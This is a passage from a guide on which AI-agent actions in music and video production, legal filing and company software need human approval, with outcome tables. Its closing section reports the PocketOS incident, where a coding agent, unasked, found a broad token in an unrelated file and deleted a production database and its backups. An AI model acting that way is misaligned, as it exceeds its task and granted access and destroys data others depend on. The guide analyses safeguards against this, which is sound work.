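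The clearest documentation is for Max for Live, an add-on for building devices and scripts inside Ableton Live. Cycling '74's *Creating Devices that use the Live API* explains that scripts can change Live through a component called live.object, which imitates a user's actions and adds them to the undo history. Another component, live.remote~, is meant for rapid, continuous changes to a control. An answer on Cycling '74's forum, in *Parameter Modulation...without Adding to Undo History*, states that live.remote~ leaves no undo history. So if an agent built a device that swept a filter with live.remote~, the undo command might skip the sweep and reverse the producer's own last edit.

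Connectors often use a separate script inside Live, which this documentation doesn't cover, and their makers describe undo in ways that seem to conflict. Glama lists one Ableton connector with an undo tool, described as a "safety net for destructive operations". Glama's *delete track* entry for another connector warns that a deletion "cannot be undone via API". Both could be accurate, since the warning may mean only that the agent has no undo tool, while the producer can still undo the deletion from the keyboard. A studio can check in two minutes by having the agent delete a track from a scrap project and then trying to undo it.

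Even a complete undo history only reverses changes in order, starting with the most recent. If the agent's third change was wrong and 60 good ones followed, some of them the producer's, reversing the third means reversing all 60. A copy of the project saved before the agent starts is more useful, because the producer can open it alongside the new version and restore only the damaged part.

### What connectors expose and guard

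A studio can base its standing rules on a list of a connector's tools. PolicyLayer's *Ableton* lists the 128 tools of a community-written server, of which 42 read, 76 write or execute, and 10 destroy. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, so it has a reason to make the list look alarming. It warns that 86 tools can modify or destroy data, but these include tools that colour a clip or fold a group of tracks out of sight.

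The categories don't match production work very well. Deleting a clip counts as destructive, and PolicyLayer states that such tools remove things "with no undo". Yet the same server offers a tool to redo whatever Live last undid. Committing a groove, which makes a timing adjustment permanent, counts as ordinary writing. So does setting the master volume, which is trivial in a studio but can hurt people in a concert hall. A studio should sort the tools again by how much harm a mistake would do in its own work.

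PolicyLayer recommends blocking the destructive tools until a person approves, and limiting how often the others can run, for example to 30 drum-kit loads an hour. A limit like this helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop, but it doesn't prevent a single call from doing a lot of damage. For example, Glama's *delete all tracks* describes a tool on another server that clears a session in one call.

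Deleting the wrong track is an easier mistake than it sounds, because many connectors identify tracks by number. Take a session with these six:

1. Drums
2. Bass
3. Scratch vocal
4. Guitar
5. Old synth
6. Lead vocal

Suppose a producer approves the deletion of tracks 3 and 5. If the agent deletes track 3 first, every track below it moves up one, so the lead vocal, previously track 6, becomes track 5 and the agent deletes it next. Glama's *delete track* describes a connector with instructions for agents to delete tracks in descending order for this reason. Track numbers are also easy to confuse because scripts count Live's tracks from zero, so Track 3 is number 2. Cycling '74's guide explains this correctly, but its later example of muting Track 3 uses number 3, which would mute Track 4.

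Tordo, another Ableton toolkit, addresses the numbering problem by having the agent write a plan that identifies each track and device by name. Just before making a change, the toolkit looks up the current numbers and attaches the expected names as a check. In the example above, a check for "Old synth" would find "Lead vocal" and the deletion should fail. The agent can also rehearse the whole plan without changing anything. Tordo doesn't overwrite existing clips unless the plan calls for it, or delete tracks or scenes without explicit permission. Approval requests in any studio could similarly list names, lengths and the date of the last edit, since a producer who reads only "delete tracks 3 and 5" can't tell whether those are the right tracks.

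fls-pilot puts more of the burden on approval. Its checks of the mix and the routing run immediately, but every lasting change to a project needs the user's explicit agreement. It then makes the smallest practical change, reads the result back where FL Studio allows, writes an entry in a changelog and keeps a way to roll the change back. Rollback works only where FL Studio reveals enough about the earlier state, and the connector can't restore a whole project file. Requiring approval to rename a track is stricter than the cost rule would suggest, though one proposal can presumably cover a batch of names.

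Both descriptions come from the developers, and the tools are new. Tordo is in developer alpha, and another connector's developers say in Glama's *ableton-mind* that people should not use it in production yet.

Some connectors also operate an application's on-screen controls. Glama's *Ableton MCP* describes one that selects a track, sets the range and triggers Live's export this way. On a Mac, this requires the Accessibility permission, so a producer who grants it to export a drum track also lets the agent control other applications.

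The same questions arise in video editing. DaVinci Resolve, a video-editing and colour-grading program, has a scripting interface that can remove clips from a project's media pool, delete a saved project and start a render. Removing a clip is less serious than it sounds because the file stays on the disk, but deleting a project can erase months of editing. Adobe's Premiere Pro also accepts scripts. It refers to media by location, so an agent that reorganizes the folders can leave a timeline full of missing clips.

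In Descript, people edit video by editing its transcript. Deleting words cuts the matching sound and picture but leaves the original recording intact. That backup doesn't prevent misleading edits. An agent asked to tighten an interview might cut "I don't think" from the start of a sentence and reverse what the speaker said. This is harmless in a draft, but before publication a person should see every cut inside an answer, preferably in a marked-up transcript.

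Questions of taste are similar, because an agent may not be able to judge its own result. Tordo can change a synthesizer's echo but can't hear whether it sounds good, and its instructions tell the agent to ask a person to listen and give feedback. Approving such a change beforehand is of little use, because the producer has nothing to listen to yet. It's more useful for the agent to make the change in a copy and report it. *AI Music Needs More Knobs* (Salkever, 2026) describes YouAndOrchestra, a composing system that records which of its agents proposed a change, which musical rule the change followed and what feedback altered it. A producer who dislikes a new bridge can use a record like that to find the decision behind it.

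### Who can let material out

The editor or producer in charge can normally authorize anything an agent does inside the project. Actions that affect things outside it may need someone else's authorization, because the editor or producer often doesn't own everything in the session. A musician who writes, performs and records alone may hold every role, but on a television series the editor, the producer, the rights holders and the performers are different people.

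The producer usually decides whether to send out unreleased material, within what the label or broadcaster has agreed to. A standing rule can cover routine deliveries, such as sending the current cut to the sound mixer already working on it. Anything else should wait for approval. The request should show the exact version, the recipient, and whether the recipient can forward the link, since anyone who has an unlisted link can usually pass it on.

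Publishing is similar but reaches a larger audience. The agent can upload a video privately, write the description and choose a thumbnail, then wait for the producer to approve the finished page. Taking a video down stops new viewers from finding it there but doesn't recover copies people have already made.

Music distributors, which deliver music to streaming services, typically require a submission form with the credits, the release date and a declaration that the sender controls the rights. An agent can fill in the titles and spot a missing songwriter, but it can't detect a spoken promise from the producer to the guitarist. The rights holder, or someone they have appointed, should check the form and submit it.

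An agent may compare licensing offers and draft terms, but a person should decide whether to accept them. A recorded song usually has at least two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, so the owner of the recording may not be able to license the composition. Under US copyright law, an exclusive licence is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the owner of the rights or the owner's authorized representative.

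The same applies when the studio wants to use someone else's material. Salkever writes that software can now isolate a single riff from a finished record, which used to require access to the label's tapes. An agent could put a famous guitar part into a new song in a few seconds. The studio may keep the result as a private sketch, but releasing it will generally require permission from the owners of both copyrights.

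### Voices and likenesses

If a script changes from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" after an actor has recorded the line, an agent with a voice-cloning tool could replace the word in a minute. Even if the producer owns the recording, they may not have the right to generate new words in the actor's voice.

Some laws partly answer this question. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including a simulation of their voice. Someone who publishes an identifiable person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person hasn't authorized the use, can be liable. Section 927 of California's Labor Code covers contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable for new performances if it doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and neither a lawyer nor a union represented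 the performer in the way the law requires. Rules elsewhere differ, and a union agreement may require more.

An old contract that lets a company use recordings "in any manner" is a poor basis for creating a replica of a performer. The performer should agree to the replica, its purpose, and who may use it, and a person should obtain that agreement directly. If an agent emails the performer a consent form and records a brief reply as permission, the studio can't be sure that the performer understood what the replica would say.

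An actor's consent covers only the uses the actor agreed to. If the actor agreed to corrections in one film, the agent can prepare the corrected word "Thursday" for the producer to approve. An advertisement, a sequel or a line with a different meaning requires asking the actor again. The agent should also ask before uploading recordings to an outside cloning service, because the upload discloses the voice even if nobody uses the result.

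Ordinary processing, such as removing a breath or correcting a note's pitch, shouldn't require human authorization. It changes a performance the singer gave, and singers and producers commonly agree on such work as part of the session. Generating a verse the singer never sang creates a new performance, so it should require authorization even if the tool is in the same menu.

### During a live show

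At a concert, the audience hears a mistake before the sound engineer can correct it. If an agent turns a microphone up too far, the microphone can pick up sound from the loudspeakers and produce a howl of feedback within a second or so. Very loud sound can also damage hearing. If the agent mutes the wrong channel, the singer's voice cuts out in the middle of a line.

Asking for approval doesn't work well during a song, because half a verse can pass while the engineer reads the request and decides. Reading prompts also keeps the engineer from listening.

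The engineer can instead set the limits before the show. The agent might be allowed to move the backing tracks by up to, say, 2 decibels either way from their soundcheck levels, with no access to microphones, routing, playback or the master volume. The limit should apply to the total change, because ten steps of 2 decibels would add up to 20. The engineer controls everything else and needs a physical way to cut the agent off. A studio that uses the same connector on stage needs different rules there, because stopping playback, which is harmless in a rehearsal room, would end the song at a concert.

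### Outcomes for production work

The outcomes below assume that the agent edits a saved copy of the project and that the named person has the authority. "Editor" includes whoever is in charge of the session.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Means of undoing it | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, rename or colour tracks | Brief confusion | Change them back | Editor, by standing rule | Proceed |
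| Trim, fade or rearrange clips | A worse draft | Undo, or the earlier copy | Editor, by standing rule | Proceed |
| Export under a new file name | Wasted disk space | Delete the new file | Editor, by standing rule | Proceed |
| Change the mix or effects in the studio | A worse sound that nobody notices at first | The earlier copy | Producer, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Remove tracks from the project | Lost arrangement, effects and automation | The earlier copy | Editor, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
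| Export over an earlier version | Loss of an approved mix or cut | Backup only | Editor | Ask first |
| Process a recording in place | Permanent damage to the sound or picture | Backup only | Editor | Ask first |
| Move or rename media files | Missing or wrong clips in several projects | A log of the old names and locations | Editor | Ask first |
| Delete recordings with a tested backup | Delay while someone restores them | Restore the files | Producer, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
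| Delete recordings without a tested backup | Loss of a performance or a day's shooting | Possibly none | Producer | Ask first |
| Delete a finished edit | Months of repeated work | Backup, if it works | Producer | Ask first |
| Send unreleased material to a new recipient | A leak | None once the recipient has seen it | Producer | Ask first |
| Publish a video or recording | A public error or a misquoted speaker | Takedown, though copies may remain | Producer | Ask first |
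| Submit a release to a distributor | False claims of ownership, wrong credits | Correction or takedown, with delay | Rights holder | Person only |
| Grant or accept a licence | Lost rights or unwanted obligations | Usually the other party's consent | Rights holder, or the producer for incoming material | Person only |
| Obtain consent for a voice or likeness replica and create it | Misuse of a performer's identity | Delete the replica, though copies may remain | Performer | Person only |
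| Generate a line that existing consent covers | Words the performer would object to | Delete the line before release | Producer | Ask first |
| Adjust live levels within limits set at soundcheck | A slightly poor balance | Restore the level | Sound engineer, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Make any other change during a live show | Feedback, silence or dangerous volume | None for what the audience has heard | Sound engineer | Person only |

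## Which actions in legal filing and case management should wait for a person?

An agent can draft a court document, check its dates and assemble its exhibits with little risk if the client's material stays in software the firm has approved. A lawyer should read the finished document, sign it and submit it. The signature is a personal promise to the judge, and once the document is filed, the opponent and often the public can read it within minutes. Other actions in a law office need a decision from the lawyer or the client, and many have deadlines that don't pause while the agent waits for an answer.

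### From draft to docket

US federal courts receive most documents through an electronic system called CM/ECF. A motion, which is a request for the judge to do something, goes through seven steps:

1. Draft. The agent writes the motion on the firm's drive, where anyone can still change or delete it.
2. Check. Someone compares the facts with the evidence and reads the cited cases, some of which a model may have invented.
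3. Redact. Someone removes personal and confidential details that the public shouldn't see.
4. Choose the docket event. The docket is the court's list of everything filed in a case. The event is a menu entry that identifies the document, for example as an ordinary exhibit or a sealed one.
5. Sign. The lawyer's name goes on the signature block.
6. Submit. The document enters the court's record.
7. Serve. The other parties formally receive a copy.

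A lawyer can cancel a filing before submitting it, but nobody at the firm can delete the document afterwards. The lawyer can ask the clerk to restrict access or the judge to strike it, but by then the opponent may have read it and a service that monitors dockets may have copied it.

Submitting a court document electronically usually also serves it. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, for example, lawyers who register as filers also consent to electronic service, and the CM/ECF filing system notifies the registered lawyers in a case when a document arrives. This leaves no time to catch a mistake between submission and service.

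The choice of docket event can determine whether an exhibit is public, and the system doesn't catch every wrong choice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025) explains that the clerk can't stop someone from opening a case under an event that collects no filing fee. The filer can fix that later through another event, but there is no equally good remedy if an agent files a trade secret as an ordinary exhibit.

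In many state courts, a clerk reviews each submission before accepting it. This gives the firm a little more time, but a clerk checking the fee and format won't know that the filing contains a trade secret.

### What the signature promises

Rule 11(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one lawyer in a federal civil case to sign every written motion. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned document unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

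According to Crushendo's *Rule 11*, part (b) applies to anyone who presents a document to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it". After an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that person certifies that the document has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will.

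An opponent who wants sanctions for a breach must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, although a judge can act without that delay.

Since December 2018, Rule 5(d)(3) has treated a filing as a person's signature if it was made through that person's account, the person authorized it, and their name is on the signature block. An agent that controls a lawyer's browser can supply the account and the name by itself. The authorization has to come from the lawyer, but the court's system can't verify that it did.

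### Could a lawyer authorize filings in advance?

A lawyer might give an agent a standing instruction to file routine notices under the lawyer's name. Local court rules support different answers on whether this would be valid.

The permissive reading relies on Rule 5(d)(3), which requires a person's authorization but doesn't specify when it must be given or how detailed it must be. Paralegals have filed documents for lawyers for years, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* lets a filer's "authorized agent" use the filer's login. "Agent" has its older legal meaning there of someone who acts for another, so the judges presumably had paralegals in mind. A lawyer could still argue that software under the lawyer's control is no different from a paralegal.

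On a strict reading, submitting a document is signing it, and a lawyer can't delegate that. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the signature must be the lawyer's own, not an assistant's or agent's, and that a filer virtually signs a document by logging in and submitting it. *Local Rule 11.4* of the federal court for the Central District of Illinois gives the use of a login and password the same effect as a signature under Rule 11. The California court's explanation may carry less weight now because it quotes Rule 5(d)(3) as it stood before 2018, when the rule didn't mention authorization.

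The permissive reading is probably right about the signature, but it doesn't justify filing a document the lawyer hasn't seen. Rule 11(b) applies to each document separately, and a lawyer can't have made a reasonable inquiry into one that didn't exist when they authorized it. A standing rule for "routine notices" is also risky, because a one-page notice of voluntary dismissal can end the lawsuit, and a second one on the same claim can bar the client from bringing it again.

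Submitting a court filing should be "person only". Letting the agent submit the filing would be safer if the lawyer first read the finished file and then authorized the agent to submit exactly that file. On the permissive reading, this should satisfy both rules. But it would save the lawyer only a few clicks, which isn't worth a dispute about whether the motion has a valid signature.

### The patent office's answer

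The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has much clearer rules for its own filings. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) allows AI tools to help fill in forms and upload documents, but only a person can sign, and signers must enter their own signatures. A patent lawyer can't have a secretary or an AI tool do it. AI systems can't hold USPTO accounts, and lawyers can't sponsor them as support staff. Anyone who uses an AI tool is responsible for keeping it out of applications the user isn't authorized to open.

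The guidance interprets binding regulations, though it isn't law itself. BABL AI's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI* reports that no new general guidance had replaced it by early 2026. Since 20 July 2026, the USPTO has also required a registered patent practitioner to sign the papers of applicants who must have representation, such as those based abroad. USPTO (2025) describes the patent filing system's two-step login. The login confirms who opened the session, but it doesn't stop an agent from working in the practitioner's browser afterwards.

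An agent can also create work for the person who signs. Applicants give the USPTO a list of earlier inventions and publications relevant to their own invention, and under the guidance the signer must have reviewed every item on it. An agent might find 300 items in an hour, which would leave the signer with several days of reading.

### What courts require of AI-assisted filings

US federal judges treat generative AI differently, according to Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier*. Some require filers to disclose its use, some rely on existing duties under Rule 11, and a few ban it. Judge Christopher Boyko in Ohio forbids its use in preparing filings but allows legal research tools and ordinary search engines.

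New York's state courts rely mainly on duties that lawyers and litigants already have. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from 1 June 2026. Under this policy, lawyers and litigants should be free to prepare documents with AI and shouldn't have to disclose it. Individual courts may adopt a model rule under which anyone who prepares a document with AI must review it carefully and make sure that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Their signature then certifies that they did so. Even without the model rule, a signature in any New York court already certifies that the document contains no false material facts or frivolous arguments.

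The Eastern District of Texas originally aimed its AI rule, CV-11(g), at people without lawyers, as Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) explains. Since December 2025, the rule has required all litigants to review and verify the entire contents of a document. The judges extended it because they kept receiving filings that nobody had properly checked.

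Judge Marcia Crone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas has since gone further. Her *Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires anyone who drafts with generative AI to provide a certificate. It must disclose the use and certify that they independently verified the AI-assisted parts and that no confidential or privileged information reached an unauthorized party. An agent can fill in the form, but only someone who did the checking can truthfully sign it.

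Robertson (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma, takes nearly the opposite view of disclosure. In *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, he doesn't require filers to disclose their tools, and warns that disclosure won't excuse a mistake. He holds the signer fully responsible and requires a person to verify the cited authorities.

In Australia, a practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales that took effect in February 2025 bars anyone from using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, which should be the witness's own account. Lawyers may use it for written arguments, but they can't rely on an AI tool alone to check citations. New York's policy is less strict about evidence and expressly includes affidavits among the documents that people may prepare with AI.

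An agent should therefore look up the court's rules and the judge's orders before drafting. Checking AI-generated legal content is still a person's job almost everywhere. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's view that lawyers must ensure such content is "trustworthy". UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) mentions a Texas county court that wants a licensed human to verify it against a traditional source.

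### Redaction

EDRM's *Rule 5.2* reproduces the rule that limits personal details in federal court filings. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the filer may include only the last four digits of a social security, taxpayer or financial-account number, the year of someone's birth, and a child's initials. A filer can ask the judge to protect other details, such as a driver's licence number. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri makes the filing party solely responsible for redaction, so a firm there can't rely on the clerk to catch an agent's mistake.

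An agent can search 800 pages for nine-digit numbers faster than a paralegal, and probably more reliably. But it is more likely to miss details whose meaning depends on the case. In a small town, for example, "the school nurse's younger son" may identify a child as surely as a name.

### Confidential material and *Morgan v. V2X*

When an agent reads a document, the contents usually go to the company that runs the model. In legal work, reading can therefore disclose confidential material outside the firm, even when the agent has not changed or filed anything.

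In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a manager named Archie Morgan sued his former employer, V2X, for discrimination. He had no lawyer and was using an AI tool. A protective order, which limits who may see confidential documents in a case, already covered the company's material. V2X asked the court to add restrictions on AI and make Morgan name his tool. He objected that the name would reveal his strategy.

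On 30 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell ruled partly for each side. She held that work-product protection, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, can cover an unrepresented person's use of AI, and that sending information to an AI company doesn't automatically forfeit the protection. But she required Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential information. He hadn't shown how the name would reveal his thinking, and V2X needed it to assess its exposure.

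The judge also added a clause on AI to the protective order. Neither side may put confidential information into an AI platform unless a contract bars the provider from storing or using it for training and from sharing it with third parties, except where the service depends on sharing it. Those third parties must accept equally strict terms. The provider must delete the information on request, and whoever uses the platform must keep written proof of the terms. The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most, if not all, mainstream free and low-cost tools.

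A lawyer therefore has to check the contract before an agent opens the folder. Approving each document later doesn't help, because the agent has to read a document to ask about it. The lawyer also has to check first when an older protective order doesn't mention AI. The judge in *Morgan* noted that the original order arguably already covered such tools.

Baker Botts calls the law in this area unsettled. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided the month before, a federal judge in New York refused work-product protection for material a criminal defendant had created with an AI tool without his lawyer's involvement. Lawyers may want to warn clients not to ask their own AI agents to analyse the case.

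### Producing documents and sending messages

During discovery, each side of a lawsuit gives relevant documents to the other. ComplexDiscovery's *When agents act* describes agents that flag privileged material and queue documents to be handed over. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, who can lose it if the firm sends those communications to an opponent.

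Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure in a federal case doesn't waive the privilege if it was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under the rule's explanatory note, screening documents with advanced software may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances. But the note dates from 2007, and a firm shouldn't assume that a judge would extend it to an unsupervised agent.

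Suppose an agent screens 10,000 documents, of which 400 are privileged. If it finds 95% of those and flags nothing else, 20 privileged documents remain among the 9,620 it would send. A lawyer who reads a random sample of 500 has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20. The lawyer would do better to search the outgoing set for the names and email addresses of the client's lawyers and read the matches.

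Under Rule 502(d), a judge can also order that disclosure in the case won't waive privilege, even if the firm was careless. This makes a mistake less harmful, but the opponent's lawyers may still have read the client's candid account of what happened, so a lawyer should approve every production.

ComplexDiscovery also argues that a firm may have to tell its opponent about an agent that shapes which documents the firm produces. Rule 26(f), which makes the parties plan discovery together, doesn't expressly require this, and courts have generally declined to make parties reveal their review methods. The order in *Morgan* was based on confidential material that had apparently gone into the tool, so it gives this argument only limited support. A log of what the agent flagged and why would still help a lawyer defend a challenged production.

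An agent can send clients appointment reminders under a standing rule, but a lawyer should approve any message that contains legal advice. A lawyer should also approve every message to the other side, since one sentence might concede a fact or accept terms. The lawyer should check the recipient as well as the wording. If an agent finds the opposing party's address in an old email and writes to them directly, the lawyer may have broken the professional rule against contacting a represented opponent about the case without the consent of the opponent's lawyer.

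### Deadlines, documents and money

An agent can add a deadline to the firm's calendar or move one earlier, then report the change, because the worst result is usually unnecessary work. The agent should ask before moving a deadline later or deleting one, because nobody is reminded of a deleted deadline.

Suppose an opponent serves a request for documents by email, as agreed, on Wednesday 7 October 2026. The client has 30 days to respond, until Friday 6 November. The federal rules add three days for service by post, and an agent that wrongly added those days here would change the deadline in the calendar to Monday 9 November. The entry would look correct, and the client could lose the right to object to the request.

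Deleting documents is riskier in a law office than in most places. Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant material, often before anyone has marked the files to be kept. Rule 37(e) applies when electronic information is lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be replaced. The judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party.

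An agent that removes "duplicate" emails could destroy evidence, since two copies of a message may show different recipients or times. Moving files to a holding folder for 60 days before deleting them doesn't prevent this, because a lawsuit can last for years. Nobody should delete the material while the duty to preserve it lasts, and a lawyer should decide when that duty has ended.

Closing a matter can switch off its reminders and start the countdown to destroying the file. A case may look finished after judgment while the time to appeal is still running. An agent can check for unpaid bills and open deadlines, but it should ask a person before closing the matter.

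Lawyers keep clients' money, such as a settlement payment, in a trust account separate from the firm's own. An agent can reconcile the account and prepare a transfer, but a lawyer should make the transfer personally. The lawyer should first phone the recipient on a number already in the file, because fraudsters often send new bank details by email. If the client disputes the firm's fee, the disputed part has to stay in the account.

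### Decisions that belong to the client

A lawyer can't authorize some actions without the client's approval. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow in some form, the client decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer generally chooses the means, such as which motion to file, after consulting the client.

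An agent with access to a lawyer's email could accept a settlement offer with a one-line reply. The opponent might be able to enforce the agreement, because a reply from the lawyer's account looks like a genuine acceptance. The agent can compare the offer with the likely result at trial, but the lawyer should explain the choice to the client, hear the client's decision and send the reply.

The client also decides whether to give up privilege. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) calls for a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what people enter.

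### When nobody answers in time

If a filing is due tonight and the lawyer doesn't reply, waiting can do as much harm as a wrong filing. The agent should still treat silence as a refusal by default, so the firm has to make sure the question reaches someone early enough to answer it before the deadline.

The consequences of missing a deadline depend partly on whether a judge can extend it. Under Rule 6(b), a judge can extend many deadlines for good cause if the lawyer asks before they pass. After that, the lawyer must also show excusable neglect. Judges can't extend some deadlines, including the 28 days for requesting a new trial, and they can grant only a limited extension of the usual 30 days for a civil appeal.

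For a motion due on Friday, the agent might send the finished version to the responsible lawyer on Wednesday morning, alert a second lawyer on Thursday at noon, and have the office manager phone both on Friday morning. Rule 11 requires a signature from a lawyer of record, meaning one who has formally appeared in the case, so the firm should have the second lawyer appear well before it needs the backup. That lawyer also needs time to read the motion, or at least to sign a short request for an extension. Federal electronic deadlines normally expire at midnight in the court's time zone, which is 9 p.m. in Los Angeles for a case in New York.

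It is much safer to get the client's decision on an appeal in the first week, and have the lawyer sign and file the notice then, than to let an agent file in an emergency. There is a reasonable argument for emergency filing, because an unwanted notice of appeal is usually easy to withdraw, whereas a missed one can end the appeal. In *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001), the US Supreme Court let a litigant who had typed his name on a notice of appeal, but not signed it, add the signature after the deadline, but he had chosen to appeal and filed the notice himself. If an agent filed without anyone's authorization, the firm would have to persuade a court that the filing was the client's.

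### A motion with a confidential exhibit

Suppose a supplier is suing a retailer before Judge Crone, and the supplier's lawyer wants to file a motion asking the judge to make the retailer hand over some emails. The motion is due on Friday. Exhibit 3 to the motion is the retailer's price list, which the retailer has marked confidential under a protective order like the one in *Morgan*.

On Monday, the lawyer confirms that the firm's AI contract meets the order's conditions and gives the agent access to the case folder. The agent drafts the motion and finds Judge Crone's standing order. It is unclear whether the motion needs her certificate, because she introduces the requirement for parties who submit "a filing" but then refers to a "pleading". In the federal rules, that term covers complaints and answers but not motions. The agent points this out and prepares the certificate anyway, since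 including it unnecessarily would do no harm.

The agent then makes a public version of Exhibit 3 with the prices blacked out, and a complete version to file under seal. It tests the public version by copying out the text, and the prices appear because the black boxes only cover them. It removes the text under the boxes and tests the file again.

On Wednesday morning, the lawyer receives the finished files with a summary that lists:

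- the court, case number and deadline
- the docket event for each file, and whether the public will be able to open it
- the lawyers who will receive the documents
- the confidential material in each file, and who marked it
- the question about the certificate

The lawyer opens the files and finds that page 6 of the motion quotes one of the prices. The agent had redacted the exhibit but not the argument about it, and nothing in the summary indicated this. After the agent fixes the page, the lawyer checks the citations, signs the motion and the certificate, and submits everything with a request to seal the unredacted exhibit.

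The agent then checks that the docket shows the exhibit as restricted. If it doesn't, the lawyer phones the clerk immediately and notifies the retailer's lawyer. If the price list had been the client's own secret, the lawyer should also have consulted the client before filing it, even under seal.

### Outcomes for legal work

"Lawyer" means the one responsible for the case, and the outcomes assume that the firm has approved the agent's software for the material involved.

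| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Means of undoing it | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a document or prepare redactions | Wasted time | Edit the draft | Lawyer, by standing rule | Proceed |
| Open a new set of confidential files | Breach of a protective order or of the client's confidence | Deletion by the provider, if the contract requires it | Lawyer, with the client's consent where necessary | Ask first |
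| Add a deadline or bring one forward | Unnecessary work | Change the entry | Lawyer, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Move a deadline later or delete it | A missed deadline | Restore the entry, if someone notices in time | Lawyer | Ask first |
| Sign a court or patent filing, or an AI certificate | A false promise, sanctions | Correction or withdrawal | The person signing | Person only |
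| Submit a court filing | Public disclosure, a damaged case | Restricted access or a correction, though copies may remain | Lawyer who signed | Person only |
| Send an appointment reminder | Confusion | Send a correction | Lawyer, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Send legal advice to a client | A bad decision by the client | A correction, if the client hasn't acted | Lawyer | Ask first |
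| Send a message to an opponent | A concession or disclosure | Usually none | Lawyer | Ask first |
| Produce documents in discovery | Loss of privilege, exposed secrets | A demand for their return, though people may have read them | Lawyer | Ask first |
| Give up privilege deliberately | Permanent exposure of legal advice | Usually none | Client | Person only |
| Release documents from preservation and delete them | Lost evidence, sanctions | Backup, if one exists | Lawyer, once the duty has ended | Person only |
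| Close a matter | Missed tasks, early destruction of the file | Reopen it, if the file still exists | Lawyer | Ask first |
| Move client funds | Lost or stolen money | Recall by the bank, if it succeeds | Lawyer, on the client's instructions | Person only |
| Accept or reject a settlement | An unwanted agreement or a lost offer | Usually the other side's consent | Client | Person only |

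## Which actions in office software and company systems should wait for a person?

An agent can read, draft and sort approved material with little risk, and it can correct single records if someone can change them back. It should wait for a person before it permanently deletes company data, sends confidential material to someone new, changes where money goes, or gives anyone access to a system. A court filing needs a signature, which gives somebody a reason to look at the document, but many actions in company software have no such step, so the company has to add one.

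### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes should be harmless. Crane describes four steps:

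1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one delete command with that token. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.
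4. The backups vanished with the volume, because Railway kept them in the same place.

The deletion took nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms for Railway that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the deletion took effect at once. Crane is the main source for the credential mismatch and the unrelated file. He also quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real cause, so this may not be the confession that headlines called it. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

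A different safeguard could have stopped each step:

| Step | Safeguard | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a deletion to fix a login problem | A block on delete commands until a person approves | Only written instructions to the agent, which didn't stop it |
| Finding the token | No tokens in files the agent can read | The token was in a readable file |
| Using the token on production | A token that works only in staging | Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account |
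| Deleting at once | A delay before deletion becomes final | Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but commands from programs bypassed it |
| Losing the backups | A separate copy that the customer can restore | Railway had one, but the customer couldn't see it |

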